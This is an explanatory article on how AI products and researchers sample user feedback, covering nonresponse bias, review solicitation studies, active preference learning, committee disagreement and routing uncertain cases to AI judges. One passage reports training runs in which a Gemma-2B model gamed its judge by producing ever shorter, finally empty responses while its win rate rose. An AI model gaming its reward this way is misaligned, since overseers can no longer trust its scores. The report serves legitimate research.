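A request made every group far more likely to post, especially the groups that were least likely to post without one. Strong opinions were still over-represented, but much less so. The angriest guests were about six times as likely to post as guests who gave a 7 without a request, but only 1.6 times as likely with one.

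To summarise the whole distribution, Karaman used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

score = sum over all ratings of α × log(α / α′)

Here α is the share of all survey takers who gave a particular rating, and α′ is the same share among those who posted a review. A score of zero means that the two distributions match. The score was 0.078 for guests who posted unasked and 0.016 for those who posted after a request, so asking at random removed most of the distortion by this measure.

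Asking every guest for a rating did not make the average more accurate. In a simulation of a typical hotel, the mean private rating was 4.41 on a five-star scale. The mean published rating was 4.51 if the hotel asked everybody and 4.49 if it asked nobody, a statistically insignificant difference. The two were close because most guests were very satisfied, and very satisfied guests were over-represented to a similar degree either way. Asking would still have helped a lot if the operator wanted to know how many customers had a mediocre experience.

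Only about 2% of the guests who received Karaman's emailed survey completed it, and the study includes only members of the loyalty programme, so the private scores come from a highly selected group. These guests had also just agreed to one request, which tends to make people agree to the next, and Karaman attributes the unusually high posting rates to this. A chatbot's pop-up is usually the first request a user receives, so it is more comparable to the emailed survey than to the request to post that followed.

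*The Pitfalls of Review Solicitation* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached less favourable conclusions. It studied hotels that joined a TripAdvisor programme for emailing guests after their stay, and compared how each hotel's reviews changed on TripAdvisor and on Expedia, which had no such tool at the time. The data covered more than 700,000 reviews of more than 500 hotels, according to Wang's (2026) account of the study.

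After hotels began asking guests for reviews by email, the number of TripAdvisor reviews rose by 34.3% and the average rating by 0.151 stars, but reviews became 16.9% shorter. Unprompted reviews mentioned parking, breakfast and internet speed, while solicited ones tended to praise the staff and the quality in general terms. The number of unprompted reviews fell by 15.5%. Wang argues that this was not just people who would have written anyway using the link in the email, because people whose first review had been unprompted wrote fewer reviews in total after the hotels began asking. Those who had never written a solicited review cut back more than similar people who had. The researchers conclude that being asked turned a voluntary contribution into a favour to a company, which made people less willing to contribute.

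The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The hotel group in Karaman's study chose at random which guests to ask. On TripAdvisor, the hotels managed the requests themselves, and Karaman cites press reports that some of them asked only guests they expected to be positive. That would raise average ratings without any change in how guests respond. Gao and colleagues also had no private scores for guests who wrote nothing, so they couldn't tell whether the higher average was more or less accurate.

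An experiment at Airbnb moved ratings the other way. *More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) reports that Airbnb offered randomly chosen guests a coupon for reviewing listings that had no reviews yet. The extra reviews tended to be more negative than those in the control group, which suggests that disappointed guests had been choosing not to leave reviews. Asking for feedback brings in people who would otherwise have stayed silent, which can raise or lower the average rating depending on what those people think.

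Asking for feedback can also change the feedback a company already collects elsewhere. Before the full launch, Karaman's hotel group tested its requests for one week in January 2014 at about 250 randomly chosen hotels. Over the following months, the 151 of these in the United States received 48% fewer one-star reviews on TripAdvisor than expected from the trend at 2,140 other hotels. Other ratings showed no significant change. Unhappy guests had apparently complained on the hotel's own site and felt no need to do so again. An AI operator who adds a feedback pop-up might likewise see fewer thumbs-down clicks even if the product has not improved.

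### How three AI products ask

Claude Code's session survey, which has an adjustable asking rate, comes close to the simple design in the formula. *Telemetry / Misc*, an unofficial guide to the tool's settings, describes the rate as the chance that the survey appears "when eligible" and gives 0.05 as an example. The draw is therefore random only among eligible sessions. Organisations and individual users can also set the rate to zero or switch the survey off, and disabling telemetry, the reporting of usage data, turns it off automatically. Their sessions are never sampled, and people who care about privacy or hate interruptions are probably over-represented in this excluded group.

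Users who get Anthropic's separate request for the session transcript can agree, decline or choose never to see it again, and organisations whose contracts forbid data retention don't get it. The shared transcripts therefore come only from users who were eligible, were randomly drawn, replied to the rating request and agreed to share. Programmers working on confidential code have good reason to refuse to share a transcript even when they were happy to give a rating. Anthropic trains on neither the ratings nor these transcripts, so any skew in them can mislead its engineers about quality but can't pass into the model through training data.

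Google AI Studio, a website where developers try out Google's models, asks users for a choice instead of a rating. According to Google's *Feedback* page, users "might occasionally" see two responses to their prompt side by side and be asked to pick the better one. Google doesn't say there how often this happens or how the system picks the occasion. Google records the conversation, any uploaded files, both responses, the choice and details such as which model wrote each response, and it may use the feedback to develop its machine-learning technology. Such a record could be used to train a reward model, unlike a session rating alone.

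The same page tells users not to give feedback on conversations that contain sensitive, confidential or personal information. This advice is sensible, but it makes nonresponse part of the design. To the extent that users follow it, the preference data will contain few conversations about illness, money troubles or unreleased products, however often the system asks for feedback in them.

Scale AI, which supplies human-labelled data to AI developers, has published its procedure in more detail. Its SEAL Showdown is a public ranking of language models, based on choices people make in a chat application called Playground. According to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the application periodically invites a user to compare two responses, one from the model they were already talking to and one from a rival, with both names hidden. The user can pick the left response, the right one, "both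 good" or "both bad", and the conversation then continues from the winner.

Users can skip a comparison, but the application offers that choice before it shows either response. If people could skip after reading, they might do so when the responses were long, dull or hard to tell apart, and the remaining votes would over-represent easy choices. Skipping beforehand avoids this bias because users haven't seen the responses, but other biases remain because the decision can still depend on how rushed the user is, the subject and how the conversation has gone so far.

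The choice of rival is not a simple random draw. Scale AI gives more chances to pairs of models about which the ranking has most to learn. For a pair *a*, the probability of selection is proportional to

√(Σ / N) − √(Σ / (N + 1))

where *N* is the number of times the system has already selected that pair and Σ is the estimated variance of its win rate, meaning how much individual results vary. The first term is roughly the current uncertainty about the win rate, and the second is what the uncertainty would be after one more comparison. The rule thus favours pairs for which another vote would reduce uncertainty most. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 25 comparisons behind it gets about eight times the probability of one with 100.

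The system can't follow the rule exactly, because one of the two models must be the one the user is already using. It first draws a pool of pairs by the formula, then waits for users whose current model is in one of those pairs. Ordinary use leans heavily towards GPT-4.1, but the resulting comparisons are spread more evenly over the models. That suits a ranking, because a rarely used model needs enough votes to be ranked reliably. A plain count of the votes would be a poor measure of how satisfied Playground's users are, since it gives rarely used models more weight than their share of use.

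The people who vote are also a particular group. Gu (2025), in *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, says they are contributors to Outlier, Scale's platform for people who work on AI data, and can opt out of voting altogether. According to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), they are not paid to take part but get free access to models that would typically cost hundreds of dollars a month. Their median age is 31, and nearly 89% have a college education. About a third are in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe.

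Gu presents the rankings as representative of a global user base, unlike leaderboards that depend on hobbyists. The figures partly support this. A few enthusiasts don't dominate, since around 60% of participants made three comparisons or fewer, and users with fewer than 20 account for 95% of the total. But the participants do data work for an AI company and mostly hold degrees, so they differ greatly from the general public, and random requests within Playground can't reach anyone who doesn't use it.

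### Interruption, fatigue and careless answers

A feedback request takes the user's time and attention. *Disable “How is Claude doing this session” feedback prompts in Claude Code*, a short blog post, describes the survey as appearing "mid-flow" and explains how to turn it off. We can't tell from one irritated programmer how common the reaction is, but the post illustrates how the burden of these requests becomes a sampling problem, because a user who turns the survey off after one badly timed request is missing from every later sample.

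Some users who stay will answer just to make the question go away. If 20% of the replies were random clicks on thumbs up or thumbs down, a true satisfaction rate of 82% would be measured as 0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 50%, or 75.6%, even with no nonresponse bias. Random clicks also distort side-by-side choices. When one response leads another by two points on the Bradley–Terry scale, users who pay attention prefer it 88% of the time. If a fifth of the choices were random, that would fall to about 80%, and a reward model trained on them would estimate a lead of only 1.4 points. The model would still rank the two responses correctly, but it would underestimate how strongly users prefer the better one.

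Some hasty choices follow a pattern. On SEAL Showdown, a response 2,000 tokens longer than the other response won 67% of comparisons, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20% (a token is a word or part of one). Users also tended to favour responses that loaded more slowly, and Scale AI suspects that they associate slower loading with more careful thinking. Longer answers may well be better on average, so the length result doesn't prove that users were judging by appearance. Scale AI adds terms for length, formatting and loading time to its Bradley–Terry model to separate their effects from other influences on users' choices. It also adds a term for whether the response came from the model already in the conversation.

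Operators limit how often they ask for feedback to avoid bothering users, and how they apply the limit affects the sample. *Do Review Solicitations Elicit Reviews Where They Matter* (Choi, Kim and Seo, 2026) studied a South Korean clothing retailer whose contract included a fixed number of text messages a month. The retailer asked every customer for a review from the first of the month until the messages ran out. This helped the study, because whether a customer got a message had little to do with the product, but it would be a poor way to sample feedback on an AI system. Conversations late in the month would have no chance of selection, so a fault that appeared on the 25th, after the requests ran out, would not affect the ratings until the next month. Spreading the same number of requests randomly over the month avoids this problem.

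In the same study, identical messages had an estimated effect on reviewing of 0.4% for products with no reviews yet and as much as 1.7% for products that already had some. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to customers' reluctance to post the first review. Chatbot users don't usually see one another's ratings, so that reluctance probably doesn't apply to them, but the result shows that circumstances can change response probabilities even when the request stays the same. Choi and colleagues also cite later work by Karaman in which customers who had been asked for reviews went on to spend less with the brand, an effect that counting replies would not detect.

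The timing of a request within a conversation affects who answers and what they are judging. A programmer who rates a repair before running the code can judge only whether it looks right, not whether it works. Asking later gives better-informed ratings, but some users will have left by then, and those who gave up in frustration may be the first to go.

Suppose the invented assistant asks its question at the end of each of the 2,000 sampled conversations, and a third of the 360 dissatisfied users have closed the window by then. If a fifth of the remaining 240 reply, as before, the operator gets 48 negative answers alongside the 164 positive ones. Measured satisfaction rises to 77%, from 69.5% when everyone in the sample was asked. This is closer to the true 82%, but only because losing unhappy users early partly offsets their greater readiness to reply. If a later version of the assistant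 kept those users until the end without satisfying any more of them, its measured satisfaction would fall.

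## What happens when the system asks where it is uncertain?

A system that asks for feedback where it is uncertain gets answers it couldn't have predicted, which should make each one more useful for training. Those answers come mostly from hard cases, so they represent ordinary use poorly. In tests, the training benefit has also been less reliable than the theory suggests.

The theory comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the current model helps choose which examples people label next, here by rating a response or choosing between two. If a reward model already gives a 99% chance that users will prefer a correct total to a wrong one, asking a user will almost certainly confirm the prediction, and training on the answer will hardly change the model. A label is more useful where the model can't predict it. Random sampling doesn't account for this. Of the 2,000 requests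 that the invented assistant's operator sent at random, about 1,600 went to routine conversations, where nine in ten users are satisfied.

### Scores for uncertainty

One way to rank conversations is by the entropy of the model's responses, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the things it might write. For a prompt *x* and possible responses *y*, it is

H(x) = − sum over y of p(y | x) × log p(y | x)

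Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the model would write one response 98% of the time and another 2%. The entropy is about 0.10. If a user wants a name for a bakery and the model would give each of four names equally often, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39. A system following this rule would therefore ask for feedback on the bakery request.

A language model's entropy can't be calculated exactly because there are too many possible responses to sum over. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) estimates it by drawing eight responses per prompt and averaging their negative log-probabilities. Because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, long responses tend to raise the estimate whether or not the model is uncertain. Entropy also doesn't measure what users prefer. The model might be uncertain which of the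 four bakery names to suggest when the user would find them all equally good.

For side-by-side choices, a more direct score is how close the predicted preference is to 50%. If *p* is the predicted chance that the user picks response A, the entropy of the choice, in bits, is

h(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A tie has an entropy of 1 bit. A one-point lead on the Bradley–Terry scale, which means a 73% chance of winning, has an entropy of 0.84 bits, and a two-point lead has 0.53.

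Expected information gain goes further by considering several versions of the reward model that all fit the data so far:

gain = h(average of p) − average of h(p)

With two such versions, the score works out as follows.

| Pair of responses | Version 1: chance A wins | Version 2: chance A wins | Average | Expected gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two bakery names | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Blunt or gentle correction | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.53 bits |
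| Right or wrong total | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |

The bakery names and the corrections have the same average prediction, so a rule based on closeness to 50% ranks them equally. But an answer about the corrections would count heavily against one version, while an answer about the bakery names wouldn't favour either. The score comes from Bayesian active learning, which Houlsby and colleagues applied to preference learning in 2011. The same reasoning supports asking when several separately trained models disagree.

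### Doubt that more answers can't remove

Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more data can remove it and aleatoric if not. In feedback, aleatoric uncertainty arises because users differ in taste and the same user may choose differently on another day. A thousand answers about the bakery names might establish that users split evenly. The model's prediction of 50% would then be accurate, but a system that asks whenever the prediction is near 50% would keep asking.

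Users' answers are noisy on close pairs for the same reason. If one response leads by 0.2 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, users choose it about 55% of the time, and the operator needs about 270 independent choices before the majority has a 95% chance of being right. If it leads by two points, three choices are enough.

Noisy choices can still be informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information from one choice about the gap between two responses' scores is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the user picks the first response. This product is 0.25 for a tie and 0.105 for a two-point lead. It therefore takes many choices to find out which response in a close pair is better, but close pairs are a good way to measure how much a feature shared across pairs, such as length, matters to users in general. This advantage shrinks if users pick the response on the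 left or click at random when the two are similar.

AI judges, which most of the research uses in place of people, are inconsistent too. Muldrew and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judge each of 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 repeated its choice more than 90% of the time, but GPT-3.5 did so only about 60% of the time, when choosing at random would give 50%.

### Active preference learning

Muldrew and colleagues built uncertainty scores into a training loop for direct preference optimisation. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a version of it that works like this:

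1. Draw a batch of prompts and generate several responses to each with the current model.
2. Rank the prompts by entropy and keep those with the highest.
3. For the remaining prompts, calculate how strongly the model favours one response in each pair, and keep the pairs with the largest difference.
4. Have a judge choose the better response in each of those pairs.
5. Train the model on the choices, then start again with the updated model.

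Step 3 uses the reward that direct preference optimisation fits implicitly:

implicit reward of y = β × log(current probability of y / starting probability of y)

The constant β controls how close the model must stay to its starting version. With β at 0.2, a response that training has made about 148 times as likely gets a reward of 1, and a response whose probability hasn't changed gets 0.

In step 3, the method chooses the pairs with the largest margins. Muldrew and colleagues write that they "prioritize prompt/completion pairs with higher differences". The method therefore selects prompts where the model is unsure what to write, then pairs where it is most sure which response is better. Papers that compare their own methods with this one describe step 3 in contradictory ways. Oh and colleagues say it chooses the largest margins, but *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) says it favours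 pairs on which the model has low confidence, which would mean the smallest margins. If the *COACT* experiments followed that description, they tested the opposite rule under the same name.

Muldrew and colleagues chose large margins in order to catch confident mistakes. In direct preference optimisation, the weight of a pair in a training step is

weight = sigmoid(implicit reward of the loser − implicit reward of the winner)

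The weight is 0.88 if the model scored the losing response two points above the winner, 0.5 if it scored them equally, and 0.12 if it scored the winner two points higher. Choosing pairs with large margins therefore raises the weight only when the model is wrong. If it is wrong on half of these pairs, the average weight is 0.5, the same as for ties, so the weights alone can't explain a benefit unless the model is wrong more often than right. Pairs with large margins may also help because their responses tend to be clearly different, which makes the verdicts more reliable.

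The method helped in the original experiments. A 774-million-parameter model learned to complete film reviews in a positive tone, and an 805-million-parameter model learned to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 supplied the labels and also judged the results. After 256 labels, the film-review model beat its starting version 82% of the time when trained on large-margin pairs and 76% when trained on random ones. After 768 labels, the gap had narrowed to 90% against 88%. The summarisation model beat human-written summaries 60% of the time after 512 labels on large-margin pairs, compared with 56% on random pairs. Ranking by entropy alone did about as well as choosing at random.

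The strategies did not differ discernibly after the first batch of 128 labels, because the current and starting probabilities are equal before any training. The formula therefore makes every implicit reward zero, and step 3 has no differences to rank by.

### The test against random choice

Oh and colleagues suspected that active selection would help newer models less, because these models already know a great deal from their initial training. They trained four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction-following. The judges ranged from a weak reward model (DeBERTa) through two stronger ones (Skywork and Beaver) to three sizes of GPT-5. For each combination they tested, they trained the model three times with active selection and three times with random selection, using the same number of labels.

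Active selection gave no consistent gain. Random selection had the higher average win rate against the starting model in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six in which a version of GPT-5 was the judge. Some differences were large. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B beat its starting version 85% of the time after random selection and 66% after active selection. When Skywork judged performance on general instructions, active selection did better for all three models, but the results varied so much between runs that this is weak evidence of an advantage.

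Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection. One cycle of choosing pairs and training on them took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. Much of the extra work goes into calculating entropies and margins for pairs that the method then discards.

Oh and colleagues found one kind of case where active selection seemed useful. Some training runs collapse, meaning the model learns to score well with the judge while losing its general abilities. In one example, a Gemma-2B model trained with the Beaver judge wrote shorter and shorter responses until every sampled response was empty, while its win rate rose above 70%. After random selection on the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B's scores on standard ability tests fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with Beaver as judge and 12.4 points with DeBERTa. After active selection, its scores hardly changed.

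Those averages reflect a few disastrous runs, and there were only three runs per setting. Active selection also didn't prevent collapse everywhere. On general instructions with DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.4 points after active selection and gained 1.1 after random selection. Active selection may protect fragile models, but not reliably.

The study tests one active method on models no larger than 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't rule out gains from other ways of choosing. Three papers from 2026 report such gains.

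### Where careful selection paid off

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods for choosing which two responses to show a judge. For each prompt, 30 openly available language models each wrote a response. A small group of reward predictors estimated the quality of each response and the uncertainty of that estimate, and each method then picked two responses for a large language model to judge. The researchers used each resulting dataset to train a standard reward model and, separately, to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model.

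Two of the rules were new, and both select pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response would beat the other most decisively if the estimates erred in that response's favour. DRTS draws plausible quality scores at random from the model's estimates and takes the response with the highest score, then draws again and takes the one with the lowest. The table compares them with three other rules. The middle column gives the fine-tuned model's average gain on four tests, and the last column gives the reward model's gain on RewardBench 2, which tests how well it recognises better responses.

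| How the rule chooses a pair | Gain after fine-tuning (points) | Gain of reward model (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Large predicted gap (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Large predicted gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always the same small and large model (DeltaQwen) | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the large-gap rules did better than models fine-tuned on 60,000 random pairs. This is strong evidence that the choice of pairs can matter a great deal, but much weaker evidence for asking where the model is uncertain, because the rule that chose uncertain pairs did worse than random choice for fine-tuning. For the reward model, that rule did slightly better than random choice, but by less than the two points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant.

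The DeltaQwen result points the same way. DeltaQwen always pairs a response from a very small model with one from a much larger model of the same family and assumes the larger model's response is better, so it needs no judge. It had the best average after fine-tuning, although most of its advantage came from a single test and it did badly with two other training methods. Melikidze and colleagues argue that wide gaps in quality provide a cleaner signal than close comparisons between good answers. That fits the Bradley–Terry arithmetic, but they used an AI judge throughout and did not measure how people answer.

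Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start from the opposite intuition, that near-ties are the most informative. They want a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, and they score a pair by how far its estimate is from settling which response is better:

remaining uncertainty = margin of error − size of the estimated lead

Suppose the model estimates that one recipe leads another by 3 points, give or take 2, and that one email leads another by 0.2 points, give or take 0.5. Subtracting the lead from the margin of error gives a score of −1 for the recipes and 0.3 for the emails, so the system asks about the emails. The recipe estimate is less precise, but its whole range favours the same recipe. Under a rule based only on the margin of error, the system would ask about the recipes.

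In a simplified case with *d* unrelated comparisons, one of which has a small gap of ε, Zhao and Jun prove that the number of labels their rule needs grows roughly as d + 1/ε². For a rule based on the margin of error alone, the number grows roughly as d/ε², because that rule keeps selecting comparisons that are already settled. With 100 comparisons and a gap of 0.1, these expressions equal 200 and 10,000, although the actual numbers also depend on constants the expressions leave out.

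Zhao and Jun also tested their rule on recorded choices from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Across 50 repetitions, it led to better predictions of unseen choices than random selection and four other rules. Asking about the pairs with the smallest estimated leads did worse early on and caught up later, presumably because the early estimates were too poor to show which pairs were close.

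The proofs assume that the reward model can represent people's true preferences and that no pair is exactly tied. For a true tie such as the bakery names, the range would always include zero, so no number of answers would settle the question. The experiment trained only a final scoring layer on top of a fixed language model, and Zhao and Jun leave open how much a better reward model would improve the assistant.

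The CoAct system of Xu, Parmar and colleagues works on maths and physics problems, where uncertainty is easier to measure. The model answers each problem eight times, and its consistency is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. The system sends the least consistent cases to GPT-5, which judges them using the correct answers. It also sends some consistent cases that look unlike problems the model is known to get right. For the rest, it trains on the most common answer as the preferred one, without asking for feedback.

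With CoAct, Llama3-8B solved 43.6% of a set of school maths problems after four rounds of 300 questions to the judge, compared with 34.6% when the system chose its questions at random. But CoAct also labels its own data and writes new practice problems. Without these additions, the result was 36.4%, so the choice of questions accounts for only about two of the nine points. Selection alone did no better than random choice on harder competition problems (12.0% against 12.1%), but it helped on physics (13.5% against 9.6%).

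### Why the results differ

These studies differ in so many ways that none of them can show which difference matters, but some explanations are more plausible than others.

One difference between the studies is where the responses come from. Oh and colleagues generated all the candidates for a prompt with the model they were training, so the responses were probably much alike and there were few bad pairs to avoid. The 30 models in the Melikidze study differed widely in ability, so a selection rule had much more varied pairs to choose from. A deployed assistant is closer to the setup in Oh and colleagues' study, since operators usually draw both responses from their current models.

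Which pairs are worth labeling also depends on what the labels are for. Zhao and Jun wanted a reward model that gets every ranking right, including the close ones, so close pairs are valuable for that purpose even though each answer is noisy. Fine-tuning an assistant directly on pairs depends more on having clearly good responses paired with clearly worse ones. InfoMax did slightly better than random choice for the reward model but worse for fine-tuning, which is consistent with this explanation.

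Selection also seems to help least where the model is already good, probably because there is less room for improvement. In the CoAct experiments, a stronger base model, Qwen3-4B, finished between 93.6% and 94.8% on school maths whichever method chose the questions. On physics problems, where it started at 36%, two of the active methods reached 51% and 52%, compared with 44% for random choice. Selection can therefore still help recent models on some tasks, though a reader of *Random Is Hard to Beat* might conclude otherwise.

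### Sending uncertain cases to an AI judge

An operator can also use uncertainty to decide when to consult a stronger AI system, without asking the user. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a fast reward model on 6,766 human preference pairs and sent the cases it was unsure about to DeepSeek-R1, a slower model that reasons before giving a verdict.

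Their score covers only the uncertainty that more data could remove. It rises as a pair of responses becomes less like anything in the training data, regardless of whether the two are close in quality. A stronger judge helps little when people are evenly divided.

Measuring this uncertainty separately for each response would be misleading, because the predicted choice depends only on the difference between scores. If one version of a reward model scores every response ten points higher than another version does, both still predict the same choices. Xu, Lu and colleagues therefore trained a model that takes both responses as input and estimates the difference directly.

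The table compares the combined system with one that sends the same number of pairs to the judge at random. It shows how often each picked the better response on two sets of test pairs, RewardBench and the harder RM-Bench.

| Test | Share sent to the judge | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
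| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

With no judge, accuracy was 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench. Choosing pairs by uncertainty beats choosing at random more reliably here than in active preference learning, probably because the judge's verdict immediately replaces a doubtful prediction. In active learning, an answer is useful only if training on it improves the model's behaviour elsewhere. The gain was correspondingly smaller when Xu, Lu and colleagues trained an assistant with the combined system. With about 18% of pairs going to the judge, the assistant won 29.8% of comparisons on a standard test, against 28.5% with random routing and 28.1% with no judge.

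A threshold on uncertainty can't catch mistakes that the reward model is confident about. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where a wrong response may have the more attractive style, the combined system sent 44% of all pairs to the judge and reached 65% accuracy, while the judge alone reached 79%.

Routing spares users an interruption, but it replaces their opinion with the judge's. That is reasonable for checking whether a program runs, but questionable for deciding how bluntly the assistant should correct people. Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest that the most uncertain cases could go to human annotators instead, which would also add kinds of response that the training data lacks.

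### From annotators to users

These studies used AI judges or choices that people had recorded earlier, rather than interrupting users in the middle of a task, so every question got an answer. In a deployed product, many requests for feedback go unanswered, and whether users respond may depend on how satisfied they are. This can cancel the benefit of choosing the right conversations to ask about.

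Speed is another obstacle. An annotator can wait while a computer generates eight responses and calculates their entropy, but a user in a chat may not. Users are also poor judges of answers to some of the questions on which a model is most uncertain. GPT-5 was given the correct answers when it judged physics problems for CoAct, whereas someone who asks an assistant a physics question usually doesn't know the answer.

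The scores carry over, and so does the warning that random choice is a strong baseline that any trial should include. The case for asking under uncertainty is stronger when the aim is to find failures, as in the *EgoVeil* experiment. CoAct found failures even more effectively by looking for consistent answers to unfamiliar problems, and between 83% and 87% of the preference pairs it selected were wrong.

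The rule badly distorts measured satisfaction. Suppose the invented assistant recognises hard conversations perfectly and asks only in those. Users are satisfied with half of hard conversations, so if everyone answered, measured satisfaction would be 50% instead of the true 82%. If satisfied users answer 10% of the time and dissatisfied users 20%, the measured figure drops to 33%. The table applies those response rates to 2,000 requests.

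| Where the system asks | Positive answers | Negative answers | Measured satisfaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All conversations, at random | 164 | 72 | 69.5% |
| Hard conversations only | 100 | 200 | 33.3% |

Asking where the system is uncertain gives an engineer looking for failures nearly three times as many complaints from the same number of requests. But the 8,000 dissatisfied users in routine conversations, 44% of the total, are never asked unless the operator keeps a minimum asking rate for those conversations.

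The figure is also an unreliable measure of progress, because the set of conversations that trigger a request changes with the model. Suppose that users are satisfied in 60% of one group of 10,000 hard conversations and in 40% of the other 10,000. A new version raises satisfaction in the first group to 90%, and those conversations no longer trigger a request. True satisfaction rises from 82% to 85%. Even if everyone who is asked replies, measured satisfaction falls from 50% to 40%, because the system now asks only in the second group.

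## What happens when disagreement or dissatisfaction triggers the question?

Systems that ask for feedback when there is disagreement get it mostly on unfamiliar or contested questions, while those that ask when a user seems unhappy get it mostly on visible failures.

Disagreement can be among reward models or among users. Several reward models may score answers about an obscure spreadsheet function differently because their training data contained nothing similar, even though every user would choose the same answer. Users may also split between a short summary and a long one when every model correctly predicts that split. Dissatisfaction is separate from both kinds of disagreement, since a user can be annoyed by an answer that all the models score highest and most other people would prefer.

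| Trigger | What it over-represents | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | Unfamiliar topics and erratic responses | Mistakes that all the models share |
| People disagree | Matters of taste, vague requests, contested values | Errors that everyone recognises |
| A user seems unhappy | Visible failures, and correct but unwelcome answers | Failures that users don't notice or mention |

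### Query by committee

Query by committee means training several models for the same task and asking a person about the cases where their predictions differ most. Engineers usually make the models differ by giving each one a different random sample of the data or different starting values.

One way to measure disagreement is to count votes. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) uses a score that is 0 when every reward model favours the same option and 1 when the models split evenly, and it asks a person only when the score exceeds a threshold. A simple formula with these properties is 4 × v × (1 − v), where *v* is the share of models that favour response A. Another way is to take the variance of the models' predictions:

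variance = average over models of (model's prediction − average prediction)²

The two measures can give very different results for the same pair of responses.

| Pair of responses | Chance that A wins, from four models | Vote score | Variance |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Two bakery names | 52%, 51%, 49%, 48% | 1 | 0.00025 |
| Blunt or gentle correction | 90%, 80%, 20%, 10% | 1 | 0.125 |
| Right or wrong total | 96%, 95%, 93%, 92% | 0 | 0.00025 |

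Counting votes has the same weakness as asking whenever a prediction is near 50%, because it also ranks the bakery names as high as the corrections. The variance, like expected information gain, is high only for the corrections.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on people's choices. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. To choose which pairs to show, the system drew ten times as many as it needed, used three reward predictors to predict the person's choice for each pair, and selected the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

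Christiano and colleagues compared choosing queries by variance with choosing them at random, using 700 labels for each robot task and generally 5,500 for each Atari game. Choosing by variance made performance worse on some tasks. They called their rule a crude approximation and suggested that a better one would estimate how useful each answer would be. The labels in this comparison came from a program that preferred whichever clip had the higher true score, so the test did not include the inconsistent answers that people give.

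The same experiments gave clearer evidence about when to ask. Agents did poorly if all the questions came at the start of training, because they later reached situations that the early answers didn't cover. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies.

Later work with simulated robots was more favourable to committees. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) adopted ensemble variance because it reliably gave better results than the other selection methods considered. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that ensemble disagreement beat random queries on a simulated running task whether training began with 25, 50 or 100 labels. The advantage was largest at 50, probably because 25 labels were too few to train a useful committee, while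 100 were enough to train a good reward model without careful selection. In *LEMUR* (2026), picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger brought only a modest gain over random choice, and the length of behaviour covered by each question mattered more.

Newer evidence from language models gives committees less support. Melikidze and colleagues predicted reward with an ensemble of small networks on top of one fixed language model. InfoMax, which did worse than random choice for fine-tuning, selected the pairs for which the ensemble's predictions were most uncertain. These pairs included a disproportionate number of responses from small, old models, which occasionally wrote a good response but often failed. Large recent models wrote good responses so consistently that the ensemble's predictions of their quality had little uncertainty. The winning responses in InfoMax's pairs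 averaged 3.67 on the judge's five-point scale, compared with 4.52 for random pairs, so the fine-tuned model learned from weaker examples of a good answer.

An operator that takes both drafts from its current model would avoid the worst of this, although a committee would probably still favour the model's more erratic responses. Committees also miss errors that their members share. The small networks in the Melikidze study all relied on the same language model, so if that model failed to detect a subtle factual mistake, they would probably agree on the wrong score.

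According to *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), researchers still use ensembles of reward models to choose comparisons and to lower the reward for responses on which the models disagree. Some systems are now designed to separate a model's mistakes from cases that are hard for any judge. In *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (2026), three AI raters label each image that a safety classifier has labelled. If the raters agree with one another but not with the classifier, the system treats the classifier's label as a probable mistake. If the raters are split, they see one another's reasons and vote again, and three stronger models decide any cases still unresolved. The system records the split votes. It also keeps a pool of images chosen without regard to disagreement, so researchers can check whether the difficult images are better training data than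 ordinary ones.

### When people disagree

In a deployed product, two people rarely judge the same response, because each conversation usually has one user. Many research datasets have the same limitation. *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, no two participants rated the same item. An operator who wants disagreement between people to trigger a feedback request must therefore show conversations to a panel or predict which ones the panel would disagree about.

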